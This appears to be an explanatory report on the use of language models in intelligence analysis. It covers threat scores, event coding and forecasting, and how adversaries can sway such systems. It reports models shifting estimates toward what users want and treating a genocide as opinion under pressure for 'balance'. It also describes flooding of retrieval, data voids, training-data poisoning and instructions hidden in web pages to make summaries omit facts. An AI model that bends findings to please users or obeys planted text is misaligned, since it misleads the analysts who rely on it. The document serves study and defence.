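The strongest models tended to inflate their estimates when asked to show a rise and to move them towards zero when asked to show no rise. The models that were most accurate when asked neutrally often changed their estimates the most. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all sharply reduced their estimates when asked to show no rise. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can identify several defensible ways to analyse the data also has more ways to reach the answer its user seems to want.

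Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful model told to "show that prices did not rise" might present its findings charitably but should leave the estimate itself alone, even if the models were following the request as an instruction to argue a case. In an agency, the larger problem is that the next reader sees the answer without the request. A commander who reads "several signs point to an attack" can't tell whether the analyst asked what was happening or asked for signs of an attack.

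The companies have since released newer models, so the ranking of models is out of date. The task also had one correct number, which most intelligence questions lack. The effect could be larger in intelligence work, because ambiguous evidence leaves more room for interpretation, but the experiment did not test this.

A user's request for balance can distort a model's answer. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested nine model configurations in simulated conversations about real conflicts. When the user pressed for "balance" about documented atrocities, five of the nine failed 80% to 100% of the time. Grok 4, for example, agreed to rewrite a summary of the Srebrenica massacre to present genocide as one interpretation among several, although international courts have ruled that it was genocide.

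Claude Sonnet 4, when allowed to reason at length first, failed only 7% of the time with or without pressure. Each rate comes from about 15 conversations, so 7% is a single failure. A Claude model also did the scoring and may have favoured Claude's answers. Small samples and scoring bias are less likely to explain the large increases in other models' failure rates under pressure, such as Grok 4's rise from 20% to 87%. An analyst trying to be objective could easily type "give me both sides" and receive a summary that treats an established fact as a matter of opinion.

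### The country and the language of the question

Much of the evidence on countries and languages comes from forced-choice tests, in which a model must pick one option from a list. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, which researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built with the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, and the researchers inserted different countries into them to produce 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a government that resents an old border treaty can either accept the treaty or send troops into the disputed area.

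When given two options, three of the seven models (Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1) recommended force more than half the time when advising the United States or Britain. No model did so for China, India or Russia. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended not to recommend force. When the researchers added a threat of force as a third option, Gemini chose it most of the time.

Gemini's switch shows how much a model's answer depends on the options it is given, and an analyst who asks for a summary doesn't give it a list of options. The scenarios also have no correct answers, and recommending that a country use force is different from predicting that it will. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that models differ, but weak evidence about how any of them would describe Chinese troop movements.

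The language of a prompt can also change a model's decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised the only nuclear-armed side in a strategy game. In an evenly balanced game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 93% of runs when the prompt was in English and 17% when it was in Japanese. Four other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least 83% of runs in every language. Switching from English sometimes increased launches. When its side was already winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese and 100% in French.

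The language of the model's reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. In the game where its side was already winning, Claude launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese, although the rest of the prompt was in English both times. With no instruction about reasoning, it launched in 40%. Because one added line can change the rate this much, the exact figures are a poor guide to how a working tool would behave.

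Language can affect simpler questions too. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) asked models which country owned each of 251 disputed territories, using 726 questions in English and the claimants' languages. It found that a model's answer could depend on the language. Two analysts who ask the same tool about the same border could therefore start from different answers if one writes in English and the other in a claimant's language.

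Training text is a likely cause. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that widely used training data contains Chinese government positions, and that decades of censorship have affected which information is available online. It also notes that ordinary differences in humour, manners and online platforms make Chinese text distinctive, so political influence does not explain every difference between models.

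A model has less freedom when writing a summary than when playing a strategy game, because the source text limits what it can write. But a long summary involves many small choices, such as whether to write "clash" or "attack", and a weak preference could tilt many of them in the same direction. The experiments on summaries are closer to daily use than those on strategy games, although they covered news and product reviews. None of these researchers measured how an analyst's estimate of the likelihood of an attack changes with the summary she reads.

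### When everyone reads through the same model

A slant does more harm if a whole agency shares it. Kryshtal warns that when journalists, aid workers and governments all rely on the same models, their accounts of a conflict will share the same distortions. Suppose nine analysts read the border reports for themselves, and each has an independent 20% chance of mistaking the exercise for preparations to attack. The chance that five or more of them make this mistake is about 2%. If they all rely instead on one summary that has a 20% chance of misleading its readers, the chance that all nine are wrong is 20%. Their agreement would also look like confirmation, as it did when several intelligence services unknowingly relied on the same source about Iraq.

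Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a search engine gives its users a set of documents to compare, while a language model merges them into one fluent answer. They do not test this argument on readers. Still, an analyst with all seven border reports would have a chance to notice that the brigades come every autumn.

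Buying models from several companies would help only if the models erred in different ways. The four models Germani and Spitale tested largely agreed about the same statements when no author was named, which suggests that they shared many assumptions. The test itself may partly explain that agreement, since the same models had written the statements. But the models in the CSIS benchmark differed clearly in how readily they recommended force. An agency that switches suppliers, as the Pentagon was doing for its classified work in 2026, could therefore shift every analyst's starting point at once without anyone deciding to do so.

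People also frame what they write, so comparing machine summaries with an imaginary neutral text would be unfair. The BBC's writers framed about half of their political summaries. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) classified 63,926 Chinese headlines and found strong framing, such as suspense or threat, in 6.8% of headlines from Xinhua, the state news agency, and 17.2% from Jingchu Net, a news site. Allen and Peterson describe an earlier experiment in which 29 research teams analysed the same data to answer the same question. Their estimates ranged from a slight effect in one direction to nearly a threefold effect in the other, and neither expertise nor prior beliefs explained the differences.

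This variation is useful to an agency. A manager who gives the same reports to two teams may learn that the evidence supports more than one reading, but this is less likely if both teams use the same model. Analysts don't always differ, though, as their shared theories about Egypt in 1973 and Iraq in 2002 showed.

A model's tendency to follow its instructions can also help when a team has settled on one theory. An analyst could ask the model for the strongest case that the brigades are about to attack, then for the strongest case that they are on exercise, and check which reports each version left out.

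## What does a machine's threat score tell an analyst?

A score condenses more than a summary does. It reduces a report or a whole situation to one number, which can look more objective than any sentence. In the 1980s the Soviet Union tried to score the danger of nuclear war this way.

### The Soviet score for nuclear danger

In the 1970s the Soviet KGB built a computer model called VRYAN, after the Russian words for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Much of the public information about it comes from a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The review was secret, but the government has since released it with some passages blacked out.

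Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* cites the review's count of more than 40,000 "weighted elements" in the model. These reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, including classified figures on the Soviet budget, workforce and currency reserves.

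The program fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power on the same scale. Its designers thought a Soviet score of 60 would keep the country safe from an American first strike, but preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

The low score may have been a fair measure of Soviet strength. PFIAB judged from American simulations that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. But the KGB's analysts also assumed that the United States might be tempted to attack if it had decisive superiority. If that assumption was wrong, the score could fall from 60 to 45 without an attack becoming more likely.

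From 1981 the KGB also ran a collection programme called RYaN, in which officers abroad watched for signs of an attack. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes how it worked, using the files of the Stasi, the East German secret police. By 1986 its catalogue listed 292 indicators, including activity in the White House parking lot and the mass slaughter of cattle. The East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of them.

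Indicators like these sometimes look alarming by chance. If each of the 226 had, say, a 1% chance of doing so on an ordinary day, independently of the others, at least one would look alarming on about 90% of days. A warning system therefore needs a rule for how many must look alarming at once to justify a warning. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no such rule in the files, and no sign that the two services had ranked or numerically weighted the indicators. The catalogue therefore differed from the weighted model that PFIAB described, and it is unclear how much the officers' observations contributed to the model's number.

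Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that officers had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Headquarters then became alarmed and asked for more.

Historians dispute how much RYaN mattered. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. PFIAB concluded that at least some Soviet leaders really feared an American attack, but said the model's influence on the Politburo, the ruling committee, was "not clear". It found no evidence of contingency plans tied to the score. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, support Gordievsky's account of the collection effort. They also show that concern about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff that autumn.

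Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that RYaN could not have brought the world close to war in 1983 because it was still a research project. A month before the Able Archer exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. The Politburo's first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic matters. Soviet-bloc officials also distrusted the computers, and one in Moscow pointed out that American systems had mistaken flocks of geese for missiles.

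These accounts are partly compatible, since leaders could fear a war without trusting the program meant to predict it. If Miles is right, RYaN did little damage because the people who understood it did not believe it.

### Four kinds of score

VRYAN's number measured strength, but readers could easily mistake it for the probability of an attack. The scores that modern tools attach to reports can be misread in the same way, because different kinds of scores measure different things, and each kind needs its own test.

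| Score | What it should measure | How to check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether an item bears on the analyst's question | Analysts judge a sample of items, including low-scoring ones, without seeing the scores | Whether the item is true |
| Source reliability | How often the source's past claims proved right | Compare old claims with later facts, subject by subject | Whether this claim is true |
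| Hostility | How conflictual an act or statement is | Trained people apply the same definitions and reach the same grades | Whether worse will follow |
| Probability | How likely a stated event is by a stated date | Compare many forecasts with what happened | How good the evidence is, and how bad the event would be |

A reliability score can be misleading if only a source's easy claims were checked. The source known as Curveball described buildings in Iraq correctly but was wrong about germ weapons. Many Western services grade the source with a letter and the claim with a number, so a good source's implausible story can still get a low grade. A language model that grades reliability from the text alone doesn't know the source's track record, so its score mostly reflects how credible the writing sounds.

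Some tools combine several of these measures into one "threat score". A threat score of 7 out of 10 could mean a 70% chance of a minor border incident or a 5% chance of a missile strike, and a commander would prepare differently for each. PFIAB recommended giving each explanation of an adversary's behaviour a rough probability and a separate rating of the danger to the United States if analysts wrongly rejected that explanation.

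The board criticized American analysts for concluding firmly in May 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, although the analysts had little intelligence on what those leaders thought. Two ratings would have made clear that even a small chance of error mattered, because if the analysts were wrong, NATO exercises might frighten Moscow into acting first.

### Turning news into hostility scores

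For decades, political scientists have used software to score hostility from event data, which are records of who did what to whom. Software finds two actors and an action in a news report and assigns the action to a category such as "threaten" or "provide aid". Predictive Heuristics' *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison* (2013) introduces two of the best-known collections. GDELT covers the world's news media, while ICEWS began as an early warning system to help US policy analysts predict international crises.

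The Goldstein scale turns these categories into numbers. Political scientist Joshua Goldstein published it in 1992 after asking a panel of specialists to rate how hostile or cooperative different types of events were. In GDELT's version, scores run from −10 for the most hostile acts to +10 for the most cooperative. An analyst can average each day's scores to plot relations between two countries over time.

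The score depends only on the type of event, so a riot by ten people scores the same as a riot by ten thousand. Averaging a day's scores can also hide violence, because one armed attack and several shipments of aid can average close to zero.

The records underlying the scores also contain errors. *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events*, published in *Science* in 2016, compared the GDELT and ICEWS databases across Latin America and found an average correlation of 0.317, where 1 would mean their counts rose and fell together perfectly. Agreement improved for weekly or monthly totals and during large surges, such as the Venezuelan protests of early 2014. Northeastern University, where one of the paper's researchers works, reported that only 21% of GDELT's protest records described real protests. ICEWS did better but sometimes counted the same protest more than once.

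Duplicate records can greatly inflate an event count. For India in 2016, GDELT listed 59,422 protest events, ICEWS about 8,500, and ACLED, which relies on human researchers, about 9,600. Steinert-Threlkeld explains in *Machine Coded Events Data and Hand-Coded Data* that GDELT merges records with the same date, source, target and event, which removes about 20% of them. This rule misses duplicates when one newspaper writes that "students" marched and another that "protesters" did, if the software treats these as different actors.

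Steinert-Threlkeld still judged the data usable for research, which is reasonable for some purposes, since both databases captured the surge in Venezuela. But an analyst who wants to know whether a particular protest took place needs to read the article behind the record.

### Language models as event coders

People code events very accurately but slowly. *LEMONADE* (2025), a dataset built on ACLED's work, describes about 200 experts who know the regions and languages they cover. A check found errors in fewer than 1% of their individual labels. The experts also write a note on each event explaining any uncertainty, which a category or score alone cannot convey. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) found that language models fell short of expert quality, but even a small model saved trained annotators time.

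*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 1,033 examples, each with two named actors. The models had to choose which of 15 categories described what one actor did to the other. The categories depend on fine distinctions. For example, an Algerian activist's hunger strike against the security forces should be labeled "threaten" when he announces it, "protest" when he carries it out, and "yield" when he ends it after negotiations.

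The researchers scored each method from 0 to 1, balancing missed cases against false positives and giving rare categories the same weight as common ones.

| Method | Score on 15 categories |
|---|---|
| Language models with category names only | 0.457 |
| Older software that matches words and patterns | 0.463 |
| Language models with short definitions | 0.574 |
| Language models with definitions, examples and rules | 0.633 |
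| A system built for this task | 0.824 |

With the fullest instructions, the models scored 0.914 at separating cooperation from conflict. They were much weaker at telling a threat from an assault, a distinction that a hostility scale depends on.

The models' answers were also unstable. When He and colleagues listed the same categories and definitions in reverse order, 21.2% of the labels changed in a sample of 312 examples. Average accuracy barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.5%, because new mistakes replaced old ones. An agency that tracked only average accuracy would miss this problem. A minor edit to the instructions could raise its count of threats by one country, and an analyst might mistake the rise for a change in that country's behaviour.

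All four models were much smaller than the leading ones, which would probably be more accurate, but the test does not show whether they would be more consistent. It also did not include human coders working from a reversed list, who might change some answers too. But an agency can train its coders once and keep them for years, whereas it may replace a model or edit its instructions several times a year.

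### Ten important items among 100,000

The base rate, or the share of items that are important, limits how much an analyst can learn from even an accurate, stable score. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 items a day, of which 10 are important, and its software flags 95% of the important items and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each day it would flag 9 or 10 important items and about 1,000 unimportant ones, so about 99% of its flags would be wrong.

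| | Important | Unimportant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 999.9 | about 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 98,990.1 | about 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The software flags about 1,009 items, and fewer than 1% of them are important. Catching all ten important items instead of 95% of them would raise that share only from 0.94% to 0.99%. The false alarm rate matters most. For half the flagged items to be important, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 unimportant items.

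If a stricter threshold caught 60% of the important items and wrongly flagged 0.05% of the others, analysts would receive about 56 items a day, 6 of them important, and would no longer see the other four important items.

An item's score can mislead for the same reason. Developers often train a classifier on a set in which about half the examples are important, because it learns little from a set with ten important items in 100,000. In that balanced set, a score of 0.95 might correctly mean a 95% chance that an item is important, or odds of 19 to 1. In the real stream, the odds before scoring are 10 to 99,990. Multiplying those odds by 19 gives an item with the same score only about a 0.2% chance of being important. Developers can correct for this if they know how rare important items are, but an analyst who sees only "0.95" cannot tell whether they did.

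### Five reports or one report five times

Analysts rarely judge a threat from one report, so they need to know how much each additional report should raise their estimate. Suppose an attack this month has a 2% chance before any reports arrive. Five reports then come in, each three times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it is not.

A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49. If the five reports are independent, each one triples the odds, so together they multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243. The odds become 243 to 49, a chance of about 83%. If all five copy one source, the odds only triple, to 3 to 49, a chance of about 6%.

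| Independent sources behind the five reports | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 5 | 83% |

A decision to evacuate an embassy could depend on which row of this table the analyst thinks applies. Software that adds points for each new report effectively assumes the bottom row. GDELT records how many articles and sources mention each event. These counts are useful for measuring attention, but 50 newspapers can carry the same news agency story.

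Reports from different witnesses may also not be independent evidence of an attack. Five lorry drivers who have never met might each report a military convoy on the same road. All five would truthfully report the same thing if the army were just moving to a new barracks. Once one report has convinced an analyst that the convoy was there, the other four add almost nothing about its purpose.

A report should not change an analyst's estimate of a threat if it would have arrived anyway. If Gordievsky was right that KGB officers had to send alarming reports whether or not they believed them, those reports were about as likely in peace as before a war, and any number of them should have left a 2% estimate of the chance of war at 2%.

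### When a model states a probability

A language model can answer "70%" without doing these sums, but several experiments suggest caution about such numbers. Hu and colleagues review evidence that models tend to overstate their confidence. In a test of short factual questions, every model's stated confidence was higher than its accuracy.

Researchers also found that models can state a probability correctly but fail to reproduce it in simulations. A model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time will give 70% when asked, but it does not generate heads with that probability when it simulates tosses. An analyst who asks a model how likely an attack is could therefore get quite a different answer from one who runs a scenario 100 times and counts the attacks. When asked for a random number between 1 and 10, GPT-4o chose 7 more than 60% of the time. Frequent sevens in a list of threat scores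 might partly reflect the same tendency.

A threshold chosen for one rating scale may let through many more items on another, even if the model stays the same, because a model that rates an item 4 out of 5 will not necessarily rate it 80 out of 100. A new version of the model can cause the same problem. Before making either change, an agency can score the same few thousand old items both ways and compare the average scores and which items cross the threshold.

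Probability words are another source of error. In 1951 a US estimate described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the writing of such estimates, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, though they had all agreed on the wording.

ICD 203 narrowed the ranges, but when software converts a word into a single number, the result is still a guess. In the earlier example of layering, three steps at 70% gave a combined chance of 34%. If analysts had called each step only "likely" (55% to 80%), the combined chance could be anywhere from 17% to 51%. A program that replaced each "likely" with the midpoint, 67.5%, would report 31% and give no sign of that range.

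A label such as "Confidence: 80%" beside a model's forecast also leaves it unclear whether the number means how likely the event is or how strong the evidence is. An analyst can avoid the ambiguity by asking for the probability of a specific event by a specific date, and asking about the evidence separately.

An agency can use past outcomes to correct a poorly calibrated score. If items scored 0.8 have turned out to be relevant 40% of the time, it can display 40% instead. This works for relevance because analysts can judge thousands of items in a few weeks. But if an attack has a 2% chance each month, the agency would wait about 42 years on average to see ten attacks. It can test the system on more frequent events, such as exercises and border closures, but a system that is well calibrated on those may still be poorly calibrated on wars.

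### Forecasting a war as it happened

Comparing a model's probabilities with those of skilled human forecasters is another way to judge them. On ForecastBench, a test that uses questions about events that have not yet happened, models did substantially worse than expert forecasters in 2024. By the October 2025 update, the best models had overtaken the general public but still trailed superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

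Testing a model on questions about future events avoids a problem with tests on past events. If a model was trained on text written after an event, that text may have included the outcome, and recall can look like forecasting skill. Suppose a model can recall the answers to 30 of 100 old questions from its training data and gets 60% of the other 70 right. It would score 72%, although its real forecasting accuracy is 60%. Telling the model to ignore what happened later does not reliably prevent this.

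In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) avoided most of this leakage by testing models on a war that began after the models' training ended. They picked 11 moments from the first days of the 2026 war with Iran and wrote 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran might disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. For each moment, the models received only news published before it. The number of available articles grew from 158 on 27 February to 1,787 by 6 March. The researchers did not remove repeated or conflicting reports.

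The models reasoned best about economic and logistical questions and less consistently about political ones, such as signals between governments. The day before the first strikes, all of them treated military action as imminent. But when asked separately that day whether Washington might favour sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave much weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva and rated diplomacy fairly likely, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated it much lower.

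An analyst can check a model's scores for inconsistency by asking it opposite questions. If the model gives a 75% chance that a government will attack this week and a 60% chance that it will not, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

Li and colleagues warned against treating their study as a conventional benchmark, and it is too small to establish calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave a 70% probability to each of 42 independent events, the share that came true could easily range from 56% to 84% by chance. The study's questions were also not independent, since they all concerned one war.

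The study's design may also have introduced hindsight. The researchers chose the moments afterward, with help from people in the region who recalled the events that had struck them most. Asking whether airspace will close across the region suggests that closure is worth considering, whereas an analyst on 27 February would have had to think of that possibility herself.

According to a review of earlier research, models given new evidence usually changed their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, which matters in a crisis. Such a tool might leave its estimate near 2% after five independent warnings. A tool that only counts reports might make the opposite error and raise its estimate to 83% after five copies of one warning.

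### Are rough scores better than no scores?

Supporters of scoring can reply that these faults matter little if the alternative is an unsorted queue. The example of 100,000 items supports this. A team with time to read about 1,009 of them would find nine or ten important items by reading the flagged ones, but only 0.1 on average by reading at random. Even a poor classifier that caught half the important items and wrongly flagged a tenth of the others would help the team find five times as many important items per hour as reading at random.

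This argument holds when the score only decides what people read first, the important items resemble the software's training examples, and nobody is writing posts to manipulate the score. A 95% catch rate could mean that the software misses one important item in twenty at random, or that it catches every familiar kind of threat and misses every new kind. The average would be the same in both cases. A classifier trained on the choices of American officers in 1941 would have had the second problem. Unless someone reads a sample of the discarded items, nobody will find out which problem the agency has.

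An unsorted queue may also be the wrong comparison, because many teams already sort their reading by hand, starting with sources that have been right before. If new software ranks a cable from a well-placed agent below a dramatic post from an unknown account, it could do worse than manual sorting. A fair trial would use the same day's items and the same reading time for both methods, then count how many important items analysts find with each.

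Rough scores are justified only for deciding what to read first. A relevance score of 0.81 is a sensible reason to read the dock worker's post before one that scored 0.40. But if someone copies the 0.81 into an assessment, a reader could take it for an 81% chance that the navy is preparing to invade.

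## How can an adversary influence what the system reports?

Even a well-designed summary or score depends on its source material, some of which comes from governments that want to mislead readers. An adversary can interfere at several steps between publication and the analyst's screen. The table illustrates these steps with the navy from the earlier example, which here is trying to hide a plan to use civilian ferries in an invasion.

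| Step | What the navy does | What the analyst gets |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, on a busy topic | Publishes hundreds of articles about ferry repairs | A summary based mainly on those articles |
| Retrieval, on an obscure topic | Publishes the only recent article about a small port | A summary that repeats it |
| Training | Fills the web with friendly text that AI developers collect | A model that tends to describe the navy's actions as routine |
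| Summarizing | Hides an instruction to the model in a web page | A summary that leaves out the ferries |
| Triage | Learns which kinds of post the software ranks low | No sign of the preparations |
| Collection | Forges a repair notice or a photograph | False evidence beside true reports |

### Flooding a search

Suppose there are 10 honest reports about the ferries, and the navy publishes 400 false ones that match the analyst's question equally well. A retrieval step that picks 20 of the 410 will include half an honest report on average, and has about a 60% chance of including none. If there were 2,000 honest reports, only three or four of the 20 would be false on average.

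Software that groups near-identical texts can reduce 400 copies to one, but an adversary can evade it by having a language model reword each copy at almost no cost. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined 84 websites in one influence campaign and found traces of instructions to a language model in articles on 50 of them. More of the sites may have used AI, because such traces appear only when an operator publishes them by mistake. The detector was also a language model and may have made errors.

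Limiting how many texts can come from one owner is a stronger defence than comparing the texts' wording, but it requires finding out who runs each site, which can take investigators months.

### The Pravda network

The most studied case of flooding is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish content from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It is separate from the older news site Pravda.ru. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced its administration to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

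NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted about 150 sites in the network, aimed at 49 countries, in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). It cited an estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 10,000 a day. Pulse-Z reports about 6,000 a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. Yet one of the network's English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month.

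The small audience suggests that the operators are writing for machines, though they may just be bad at attracting readers. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His speech shows that people close to the Russian effort had the idea of influencing AI, but not that the network's operators were acting on it.

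Three groups of researchers tested chatbots in 2025 and got very different results. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it and 18% gave no real answer. NewsGuard counted a response as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a warning.

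Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied to NewsGuard in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Working from Britain and Switzerland, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each one, and collected 416 responses. Only 5% supported a false claim. They criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting claims even when a chatbot had flagged them as disinformation.

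*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study by the London-based Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested four chatbots in five languages on broad subjects such as peace talks and refugees. It counted sources rather than false statements, and found that 18% of 300 responses cited Russian state media or other sites tied to the Russian state. The share rose from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for slanted ones and 24% for requests that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion.

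The three studies are most comparable in their counts of links to the Pravda network. These links appeared in about 12% of the responses in NewsGuard's study and 8% of those in Alyukov and colleagues' study, while ISD found two links in total. ISD asked about subjects that thousands of reliable articles cover, whereas NewsGuard asked about claims that few outlets outside the network had mentioned.

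Alyukov and colleagues explain that chatbots cite sites in the Pravda network mainly because of data voids, which are topics on which little reliable material exists. The citations they found support this explanation, since all 34 came from prompts about narrow claims and none from prompts about the three widely debunked claims. If the network had succeeded in "grooming" the models, they argue, its links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They concede that an adversary could target data voids deliberately, but point out that the network republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not other outlets cover the subject.

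Their argument about the cause is fairly convincing, though it relies on only 13 prompts. It is less reassuring for intelligence analysts than for the public, because ordinary users rarely ask about obscure places, while analysts often ask questions as narrow as "Has the navy reserved two ferries at this port?"

### Filling an empty topic

Filling a data void takes very little effort. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier describes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about an invented hot-dog-eating championship for technology reporters. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. They probably retrieved the page from the web rather than learning it in training, as Schneier's title implies, since developers don't retrain their models overnight.

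Political material gets into models' answers in the same way. The British think tank Demos took 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group sanctioned by the EU and the US, and tested five models on them in English, German and French. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers repeated or endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning what kind of source the claims came from, and 52% rejected the claims in some way.

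In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026), who led the research, adds that the group's content reached the models through 437 different links, so one source looked like many. *Haversack of RAG*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, criticizes the test for asking leading questions about made-up stories. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had since retired the model tested, which it had offered only to developers.

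Chatbots did better against false claims that someone had already investigated. In July 2026 NPR, the US public broadcaster, and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots fully debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They were less likely to leave a falsehood unchallenged than the first page of ordinary search results. That comparison matters because an analyst without a chatbot would probably use a search engine. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary results.

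Some answers in the NPR test included caveats where a reader could easily miss them. Meta's chatbot repeated a false story, supposedly from the French magazine *Le Point*, about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, and mentioned the lack of official confirmation in the sixth paragraph. A second model summarizing that answer for a briefing could easily drop the warning.

The newest measurement covers only data voids. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets did not cover. Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 20%.

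When asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral was asked the same question eight times, and its answers ranged from "no evidence" to a flat statement that Russia had taken the village.

| Study | What the questions covered | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
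| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims the Pravda network had spread | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | A mix of narrow and widely debunked claims | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Broad subjects related to the war in Ukraine | 300 | 18% cited a source tied to the Russian state |
| Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned group | 3,000 | 16.6% served the group's aims |
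| NPR, July 2026 | Recent falsehoods with fact-checks available | 180 | About a quarter failed to debunk the claim fully |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim, and 20% (Claude) or 34% (Mistral) stated it as fact |

The table doesn't show a trend over time, because the questions and definitions changed from study to study. The amount of reliable coverage explains the differences better than the date does.

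Blocking known sites is the obvious defence, and GDI tested it on Claude. Excluding 191 sites cut the number of answers affected by them from 30 of 34 to 1. But the number of answers agreeing with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), perhaps because other sites carried the same claims. The sample was too small to settle the question.

Blocking also creates a problem for agencies that it doesn't create for the public, because an analyst studying Russia needs to know what Russian state media are claiming. She would learn more from a system that retrieved the article, labelled its owner, and could report when only Russian state sources make a claim.

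### Shaping what a model learns

An agency can remove a bad website from its search index in minutes, but removing a text's influence from a model trained on it is much harder. Many developers draw training data from Common Crawl, a public archive that collects about two billion web pages and other items a month. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reported that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the Pravda network's main English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

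DFRLab predicted that these pages would almost certainly skew future models, but it couldn't test this. The model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text up to December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. When researchers gave the model the opening of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, it completed the article almost word for word. It could not do this for pages from another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of them. Developers filter and deduplicate what they collect, so an archived page may never enter a model's training data.

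There is stronger evidence that state media affect models. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues gave a small open model extra training on Chinese news articles that the government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

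The researchers also found that, across 37 countries, models gave more favourable answers about governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That result is only a correlation, and the extra training used a small model that had seen little Chinese before. The researchers think the influence so far has been mostly unintentional. Commercial models at the time could complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive state-media phrases. When Solomon Messing, a co-author, later reran the test, newer models completed substantially more of the phrases.

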